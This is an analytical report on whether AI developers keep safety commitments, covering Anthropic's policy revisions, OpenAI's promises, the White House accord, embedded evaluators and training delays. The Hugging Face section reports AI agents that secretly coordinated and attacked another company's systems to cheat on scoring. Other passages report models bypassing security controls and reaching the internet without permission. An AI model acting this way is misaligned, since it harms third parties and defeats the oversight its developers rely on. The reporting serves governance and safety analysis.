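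Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest requirements. It cites a report by RAND, a research organization, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. This is the most convincing of Anthropic's reasons, because if no company can build a safeguard by itself, a company that promises to wait for it has agreed to stop indefinitely.

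Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and denied that the company had made a U-turn.

### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments to act. Anthropic can now publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, which Williams and Freund expect to attract much less attention.

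They came to see the change more favorably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and then used its exception, it would have been tempted to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. The old thresholds also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain a commitment it won't follow. They also value the new reports, though they point out that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

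Two criticisms of Anthropic bear on its willingness to accept constraints. The first is that it could have made more commitments about things it controls, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a very capable model. These would have been a fairly small burden, so rivals' behavior doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out. The second is that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals for legislation later in the year partly addressed this criticism.

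Mowshowitz is harsher. He complains that Anthropic made a promise, benefited when people relied on it, and then treated it as less than a promise. He still welcomes the company's openness and does not argue that it should pause merely because it once said it would. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic of the first policy that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, says that Anthropic and its staff also used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones.

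Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, disagrees. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that its text always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that the company's tone and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgment.

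Thomas also says that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. The public learned of the change 13 months later, and in between Anthropic published two revisions that kept the promise to pause. Karnofsky's argument about the wording is good, especially after October 2024. But outsiders relied for a year on a promise that people inside the company were already discussing how to replace.

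Only the risk to its reputation held Anthropic to the promise. Under version 3.0, the board can approve a new policy after consulting the company's trust, and Anthropic can publish it on the day it takes effect. Anthropic evidently withstood the damage to its reputation, since nine months later it completed the largest initial public offering on record.

Anthropic did keep a less demanding part of the original policy. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, although it was uncertain whether its models had crossed the threshold. It says it could do this at reasonable cost. The promise it withdrew, by contrast, might have made it lose its position at the frontier.

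### Revisions since February

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective April 2, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that the appendix does not cover. Anthropic called the revision mostly a clarification, and said on its website that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as it had been under version 3.0. Every developer has that freedom, so the new sentence gives planners little to rely on.

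Version 3.1 also redefined the threshold for automated AI research. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic lists three more versions since then. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8 and still includes the appendix on competitors. That makes five versions in less than five months, while the policy's first version lasted more than a year.

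The roadmap has produced at least one result. In February, Anthropic set a goal of getting around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching and judged the result itself, so this is only weak evidence of what it would do if a goal conflicted with a release date.

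Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. In November the company delayed a frontier model by six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

### OpenAI's earlier promises

OpenAI once made a promise even more demanding than a pause. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) first. The company feared a late race that left no time for precautions. One example it gave of a trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*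 contrasts this clause with later warnings that made safety look like a lower priority at the company.

OpenAI can avoid keeping the promise without rewriting it, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is. Anthropic presents itself as safety-conscious, and Amodei says that AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, so someone could argue that the promise's condition is close to being met. OpenAI has continued to raise money to compete with Anthropic.

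OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, deals with rivals in the opposite way. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

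These conditions make the clause narrower than it sounds, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. OpenAI reasons, much as Anthropic does, that a safeguard achieves less when a rival already offers the same dangerous capability without it. But if five companies with strong safeguards have such clauses and a sixth releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, each of the five can move most of the way down to the sixth's standard, even if the sixth never made any promise.

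In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

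The promise did not specify how much computing power the team would get each year, so OpenAI could technically have saved most of it for the end. But the total was fixed in 2023, so it became less of a burden as OpenAI grew. If the company's computing power had increased tenfold, the whole promise would have come to 2% of the new total. If the reports are accurate, this case counts more heavily against OpenAI than the dropped pause counts against Anthropic, because OpenAI could have kept its promise without losing its place in the race. The evidence comes mainly from a team leader who had resigned and from unnamed people, and only OpenAI's allocation records could settle the matter.

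### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers have also made their restraint depend on what rivals do. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

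In the same month, Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership. Human Rights Watch replied that the decision showed why voluntary principles could not replace binding law. The pledge covered how customers use AI, not how fast Google develops it, but it weakened in much the same way as the promises to pause.

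Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor had already released a model that offered the same help, Meta could conclude that its own model didn't meet that standard and continue.

xAI is missing from the Future of Life Institute's list of companies that have weakened or dropped a promise to pause alone. That is hardly to its credit, because a company that promises little has little to withdraw.

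### The Hugging Face incident

Developers can face the same commercial pressure to set aside warnings as to break promises. The best-documented case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with AI agents that were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some recognized that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

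METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this work with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for their analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the removals were not important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigation covered what the agents did, not OpenAI's own investigation process, so it provides little evidence about why managers had not acted sooner.

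OpenAI partly fills this gap in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company says that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission, as early as late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant these observations were. They repaired the affected system and let the tests resume, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

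Under its own framework, OpenAI should have been more cautious. Fortune (2026) reported that the company rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as "High" risk for cybersecurity. That rating is supposed to trigger tighter security, as well as protections against the model behaving unpredictably or deceptively when used heavily in internal research. Outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI lacked some of the required safeguards, and asked whether the models had already reached the framework's highest category, "Critical".

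### The warnings to executives

On September 29, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident. The employees worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the article's opening, which Marcus (2026) quotes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols in response. The Straits Times reprinted the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

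The e-mails are better evidence about willingness than the signs that staff noticed in May. Nobody had explained the significance of the May observations to the leaders in charge in July, so those leaders may have been willing to act but not known enough. The executives who received the e-mails did know of the concern and, if the report is right, put the schedule first. They also turned down better monitoring, which was a much smaller demand than a pause and might have delayed a release only slightly.

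How much they should have understood is debatable. The employees were not authorized to speak publicly, and a general worry about monitoring is much less specific than a prediction that agents will attack another company. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly when outside researchers find flaws. He acknowledged that it needs to improve faster. Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, called for its management to be replaced.

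After the attack, OpenAI gave up much more than the employees had apparently asked it to. It paused part of the training of its latest models, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and moved staff to safety and security work. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

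Even then, OpenAI resumed its commercial plans fairly soon. In late August it was still delaying its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By September 7 it was rolling Astra out, although Fortune reported that the company's own researchers had warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. This suggests that OpenAI will bear significant costs after visible harm, at least for a while, but a plan that relies on it to act on a warning before harm occurs requires greater willingness than that.

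### Cases that never become public

These cases attract attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often developers keep promises or heed warnings. If a company's executives received 100 safety warnings and acted on 90, and two of the ten they ignored led to public harm, reporters would probably write about those two and never hear of the 90. The bias can also favor developers, because promises broken in secret don't appear among the cases.

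It would be a mistake to rank the companies by how much the public knows about their failures, because that depends partly on how open they are. Critics can compare Anthropic's policies line by line because it publishes them, and the Hugging Face attack is unusually well documented because OpenAI gave investigators access. METR writes that, while editing its report, it was aware that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. Like Anthropic, Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios.

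Even a biased sample can justify rejecting some plans. If a plan fails whenever one leading developer puts its schedule before a warning, one well-established case shows that the danger is real. The cases also show how a commitment can fail without anyone openly breaking it. A developer may interpret a vague trigger in its own favor, cite a rival's behavior, or rewrite the commitment before it applies. A planner can check a new promise for these weaknesses without knowing how common they are.

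Better records would help establish how common such cases are. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major companies, and that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. These logs would give a fairer picture of how the models behave. To judge the executives, outsiders would also need to see which warnings the executives received and what they did about each one.

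## Joint pledges and restraint at a cost in 2026

In the second half of 2026, employees and chief executives of leading developers called for slower progress, five developers signed a safety accord at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training new models. These events are the best evidence so far that developers would accept costly constraints. But most of them required little sacrifice from the developers, and only two companies took steps that may have been costly.

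### The employees' letter

On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day, the number had passed 1,200, Fortune (2026) reported. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. These tools would presumably include ways to check that a rival had slowed down.

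The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this helps explain why so many people signed. People could support the request without believing a slowdown was already necessary or agreeing on how bad the danger was. Dean Ball, who proposed the opt-in certification scheme and now works at OpenAI, signed while saying he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed. He wrote that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares, of the research institute MIRI, thought the wording was so mild that it hid the danger of human extinction.

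Support varied between companies. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the evening of July 28, which compares signatures with the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

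These percentages understate the support near the top. Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, all signed. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter or not heard of it before it came out.

Signers risked little, especially those at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies endorsed the letter. A developer that stops training may lose researchers who want to work on the strongest models, but the letter is still some evidence that several hundred such researchers would accept a slowdown if it applied to everyone.

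The letter is much weaker evidence that any company would slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, argued that developers must coordinate because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI endorsed the letter cautiously, expecting the world to need pacing "at some point in the future" and hoping to contribute to work led by the US government. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These statements are consistent with level 2 willingness, but a company at level 4 could also endorse a request that the government develop tools for possible later use.

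### A request to agree on a pace

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on every frontier developer to "immediately establish" a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. The developers would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would verify that each one was complying. The legislators wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities.

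They made this request on September 3 because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace laws. In effect, they asked the companies to do on their own what the employees had asked the government to help with.

A framework like this would be strong evidence of level 2 willingness, since each company would have to accept a specific limit and let someone check its compliance. The White House accord, which the companies signed later that month, commits them to regular meetings about safety standards but not to any pace of development. Their failure so far to agree on a pace is only weak evidence that they are unwilling, because less than a month separated the two documents and a request from state legislators does not protect competitors from federal antitrust law if they agree to limit their output.

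### How other leaders answered Amodei

Amodei published his first essay on pacing nine days after the legislators' statement. He wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, though he expected progress to ["still seem fast"]. Replies came quickly, and *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports two of them.

Altman posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators access, one of the measures Amodei proposed. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz reports no promise from Musk to do anything at xAI, and notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December. This fits his January statement that he would favor a pause if every competitor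 joined.

Altman's reply is the most useful of the three as evidence because he named something outsiders could later check. But none of the three named a speed limit. Agreeing that "we" need to slow down leaves open how much each company would slow, who would go first, and what would happen if one refused.

On November 30, hours after Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they want these limits to evolve over time and want developers to share safety standards. A ceiling on AI's advantage over people could become extremely costly to a company about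 to reach it, but it costs nothing until then, so the proposal should count for little as evidence in either direction.

### The reaction from China

American developers say they can't slow down for long unless Chinese companies do too. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, writing about an earlier Anthropic initiative, agreed that such an arrangement would need both countries. But they also read the initiative, along with Anthropic's limits on military use, as part of a long effort to build a story about safety that strengthens the company's market position.

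A university center does not speak for China's government or its developers, and the chief executive of one Chinese developer, Z.ai, has signed a call for a ban on superintelligence. But Anthropic has given Chinese readers some reason for suspicion. After the September essay, its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China". A Chinese company could reasonably see a joint slowdown combined with tighter chip controls as a plan to keep it behind.

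Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. This is a small start by the two governments, since a hotline doesn't slow anyone down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, would go much further. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead. He would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate. If he is right, an American pause would have diplomatic value that mere statements lack, because it would require a sacrifice.

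### The White House accord

On September 29, the leaders of five developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, they agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

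1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
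4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, though a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

The accord also required little change. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the companies had already put several of its practices in place, but that existing controls had not always worked. OpenAI's model had bypassed one of these controls before the attack on Hugging Face. The outside auditor and the board committee could be a real burden for a company that had neither. But if the auditor finds a serious fault, the company only has to make sure that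 somebody fixes it, and nothing in the four layers obliges the company to delay the model.

Every participating developer signed, including Anthropic, which had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index, and xAI, which had an F. Signing therefore does very little to distinguish willing companies from unwilling ones. Their next steps may distinguish them better, since outsiders should be able to see by late 2027 which companies have appointed an independent auditor and set up the board committee. Both steps are less demanding than a pause, so failing to take them would be fairly strong evidence of unwillingness.

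People central to the accord disagreed about what it had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, and according to Basu, he treated the matter as settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text can support either reading, since it mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense but commits the companies to the measures regardless.

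Their disagreement affects how much the signatures are worth. Amodei sees the accord as a first step toward binding rules. If Sacks is right that the accord is enough, it may make such rules less likely, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have had a selfish reason to sign. Trump had already pushed back on calls for new safety rules, so the signers could reasonably expect the accord to make binding rules less likely while he was in office.

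### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators were the first of Amodei's proposals that any company carried out. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* in October, and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in mid-November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff members of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
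| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Evaluators publish independently |
| What the company can remove or delay | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

Neither company has put a price on the arrangement. The direct expense must be tiny for companies of this size, since it consists mainly of desks, computer accounts and staff time spent answering questions. The larger cost depends on what the evaluators find. If an evaluator reported that a company had ignored its own safety rules, customers might leave or legislators might act.

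A result from early November shows that it can be hard to tell whether a disclosure hurts a company. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes an estimate by METR researchers, whom Anthropic had invited to examine internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The finding might alarm a regulator but appeal to an investor, and it appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares. Anthropic's willingness to be inspected will be tested harder when METR wants to publish something that could only harm the company.

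The sequence gives some support to Amodei's idea of a race to the top. Anthropic promised access in September without waiting for its rivals, Altman made a similar promise almost immediately, and OpenAI had agreements with four organizations about two months later. But this measure was visible and required little sacrifice, and OpenAI also had a separate motive, since it needed to regain trust after its agents attacked another company in July.

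### Withholding access and delaying a share sale

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find thousands of unfixed security flaws, including some in every leading operating system and web browser. Anthropic offered the model to around forty companies through a limited program instead of selling it to the public. An unauthorized group still used a contractor's access to reach the model that same day, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

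This restriction cost Anthropic the sales it could have made to everyone else, but nobody outside the company knows how large those would have been. The company's overall sales suggest that it could afford the loss. Its revenue rose from about $4.6 billion in the first quarter (the first-half total minus second-quarter revenue) to about $11.6 billion in the second, which began in the month Anthropic announced Mythos. A public release might have raised revenue further, but it might also have led to a wave of cyberattacks for which customers and governments would have blamed Anthropic.

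The decision is still better evidence than a similar case from 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 and released it in stages over the year. OpenAI had no business selling language models then, so it gave up almost no revenue. Jack Clark, who made the public case for that decision as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic, which by 2026 had paying customers who would have wanted Mythos. Even so, Anthropic limited only who else could use a model it had already built, and it could keep using the model itself.

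Anthropic later restricted its own testing. In October it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Nobody has published an estimate of the cost. Many tests can use imitation websites, but these are less realistic, so the company may learn less about how its models behave. The suspension had no direct effect on sales, and Anthropic imposed it only after the unintended actions had occurred.

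OpenAI has postponed the money from its share offering rather than lost it, and has tried to raise some of it privately. The delay is therefore not clearly the most expensive act of the year, even though Anthropic raised so much from its own offering. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September. By December the target had fallen to $20 billion and the private round was moving slowly, so it is unclear how much the company lost by waiting. Delaying a share sale also doesn't directly slow AI development, though it may make it easier for OpenAI to put safety first for a while, because it doesn't yet have public shareholders to answer to.

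### A six-week delay

In November Anthropic did something closer to what level 1 plans require. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

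OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September. According to Lotz, it did so after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. In August, it had slowed work on Astra over cybersecurity concerns. These delays are evidence that a company will slow down after a visible failure, and Anthropic's delay, if Amodei's account is right, is evidence that a company will sometimes slow down before a failure occurs.

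*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical employees in recent months from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If the total is about 150, that is just under 3% of the staff who listed Anthropic on LinkedIn in July, though the share of its best model-builders may be much higher. Anthropic still pays these people, but it loses the capabilities work they would otherwise have done.

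Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Stopping all progress for six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest rival, but the company's researchers can still improve existing models and plan the next training run during the delay. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

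By a rough calculation, these two views imply very different losses of revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by about $5.2 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If growth continued at that rate, a delay that pushed all of it back by six weeks would lower each quarter's revenue by about $2.4 billion. A delay that pushed it back by only two to three days would lower each quarter's revenue by between about $110 million and $170 million. The calculation assumes that sales follow capabilities closely, which they may not. It still suggests that the delay cost Anthropic something, and probably much less than a complete stop of the same length would have.

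Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement and closed up 15.9%, according to Nolan and Ortutay. Rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had spread over the weekend and may have pushed the price up, though the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown. The rise is therefore not good evidence that investors like delays. At most, it shows that the announcement did not make the share price collapse. Anthropic had also completed its share offering 11 days earlier, so the news could no longer reduce the amount it raised.

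A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it by roughly the same amount that autumn. If so, the delay was also easier for Anthropic because it lost little ground to OpenAI. The decision would then show less willingness to slow down than if a rival had been catching up.

### What a 14-day wait costs

Along with the delay, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. He recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and the AI race.

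The most that a rival could gain from such a wait can be worked out from the speed of AI progress. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 109.5 days. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. Suppose that two developers have equally good models, and that one makes no progress during its wait while the other continues at this rate. The rival's advantage at the end is

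2^(days waited ÷ 109.5) − 1.

| Wait | Rival's greatest possible gain | Rival's task length if both start at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 21.9 hours |
| 60 days | 46% | 29.2 hours |
| 90 days | 77% | 35.4 hours |

The true gain from a single wait should be much smaller, because the company keeps making progress during the 14 days. Its researchers still use the previous model and lose only the extra help the new one would have given them. The company can also sell the new model and use it for safety research. Progress depends on computing power and human work too, and both continue during the wait.

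Suppose the new model would make capability research 20% faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, the company would do what it could have done in about 11.7 days with the new one. It would fall behind by about 2.3 days, which is worth roughly 1.5% in task length instead of 9%. The delay would grow if new models contributed more to research. If a model did nearly all the research itself, losing its help for 14 days would set the company back almost 14 days.

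Waits also recur, so a company that trained four frontier models a year would wait four times, and the delays could add up. Lifland estimates that using a 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

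By these estimates, the 14-day wait matters more than the six-week delay in pretraining, although the delay received more headlines. The wait is also a better test of Anthropic's willingness to accept constraints, because the company will face the same choice with every new frontier model, including those it finishes when a rival is close behind.

Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier, and it could end the experiment at any time. A company that wanted only to appear restrained could describe a strong new model as a small improvement and start using it at once. An evaluator with an employee's access would be well placed to notice this.

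### Whether a leader profits from slowing down

Karpf suspects that this serves Anthropic's interests. A company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares has a lot to gain if everyone slows down, because its rivals are then less likely to overtake it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar accusation about the September essay, writing in a post that Berkowitz quotes that Amodei was making a case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

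The objection applies strongly to joint pacing. If every company has to wait 60 days, the leader keeps its lead, so Anthropic's support for such a rule is weaker evidence of public spirit than the same support from a company in fourth place would be. The objection applies less well to what Anthropic has done alone, because a leader that waits while others continue gives up some of its lead, even if only a little. Anthropic might still expect to profit later if its example persuaded legislators to impose the longer wait on everybody.

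Anthropic may also be seeking goodwill. Just before the share sale, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer, and on the day of the sale more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, according to Nolan. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the months before. A visible delay could help it keep staff who share these concerns. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

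The best reply to Karpf is that a plan depends on how developers behave, whatever their reasons. If Anthropic keeps a new model out of capability research for 14 days, the model cannot speed up that research during those days, whether Amodei wanted to protect the public or the share price. Regulators apply the same principle when they use fines to change a company's behavior without trying to change its motives.

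Motives still help to predict whether the behavior will last. A company that slows down because it is ahead may stop doing so once it falls behind, whereas one that is worried about a catastrophe may continue. Nobody can observe Amodei's motives, but if Anthropic still kept to its 14-day wait after a rival clearly overtook it, the commercial explanation would look much weaker.

Outsiders can't yet fully verify even the conduct. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover. That is plausible, but a planner should not have to rely on it. METR's staff at Anthropic could answer the question by reporting what the company had planned to train in November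 and what it used its computers for instead.

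## How developers respond to binding rules

A plan that relies on law needs only level 3 willingness, so it can work even if developers dislike a rule, as long as they obey it. But developers also help shape the rules. The plan can fail early, if companies block a law or weaken it until it no longer constrains them, or late, if they evade it or fight it in court. There is much more evidence about the early stage, because California's SB 53, the first American law aimed at frontier developers, has applied only since January 2026.

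### State laws

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it asked large developers to "do what they've already committed to doing" by testing their models for catastrophic risks. A company that opposes a law requiring what it has promised may want to be free to break the promise, but SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as one of the bill's most controversial provisions. Not all developers opposed the bill. Musk supported it, and after legislators made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

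The laws that followed required less of developers. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws mainly require developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. Early versions of the RAISE Act would also have required outside evaluation, but legislators removed this after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill reached the governor. Only Illinois kept the requirement, in SB 315, which passed in 2026.

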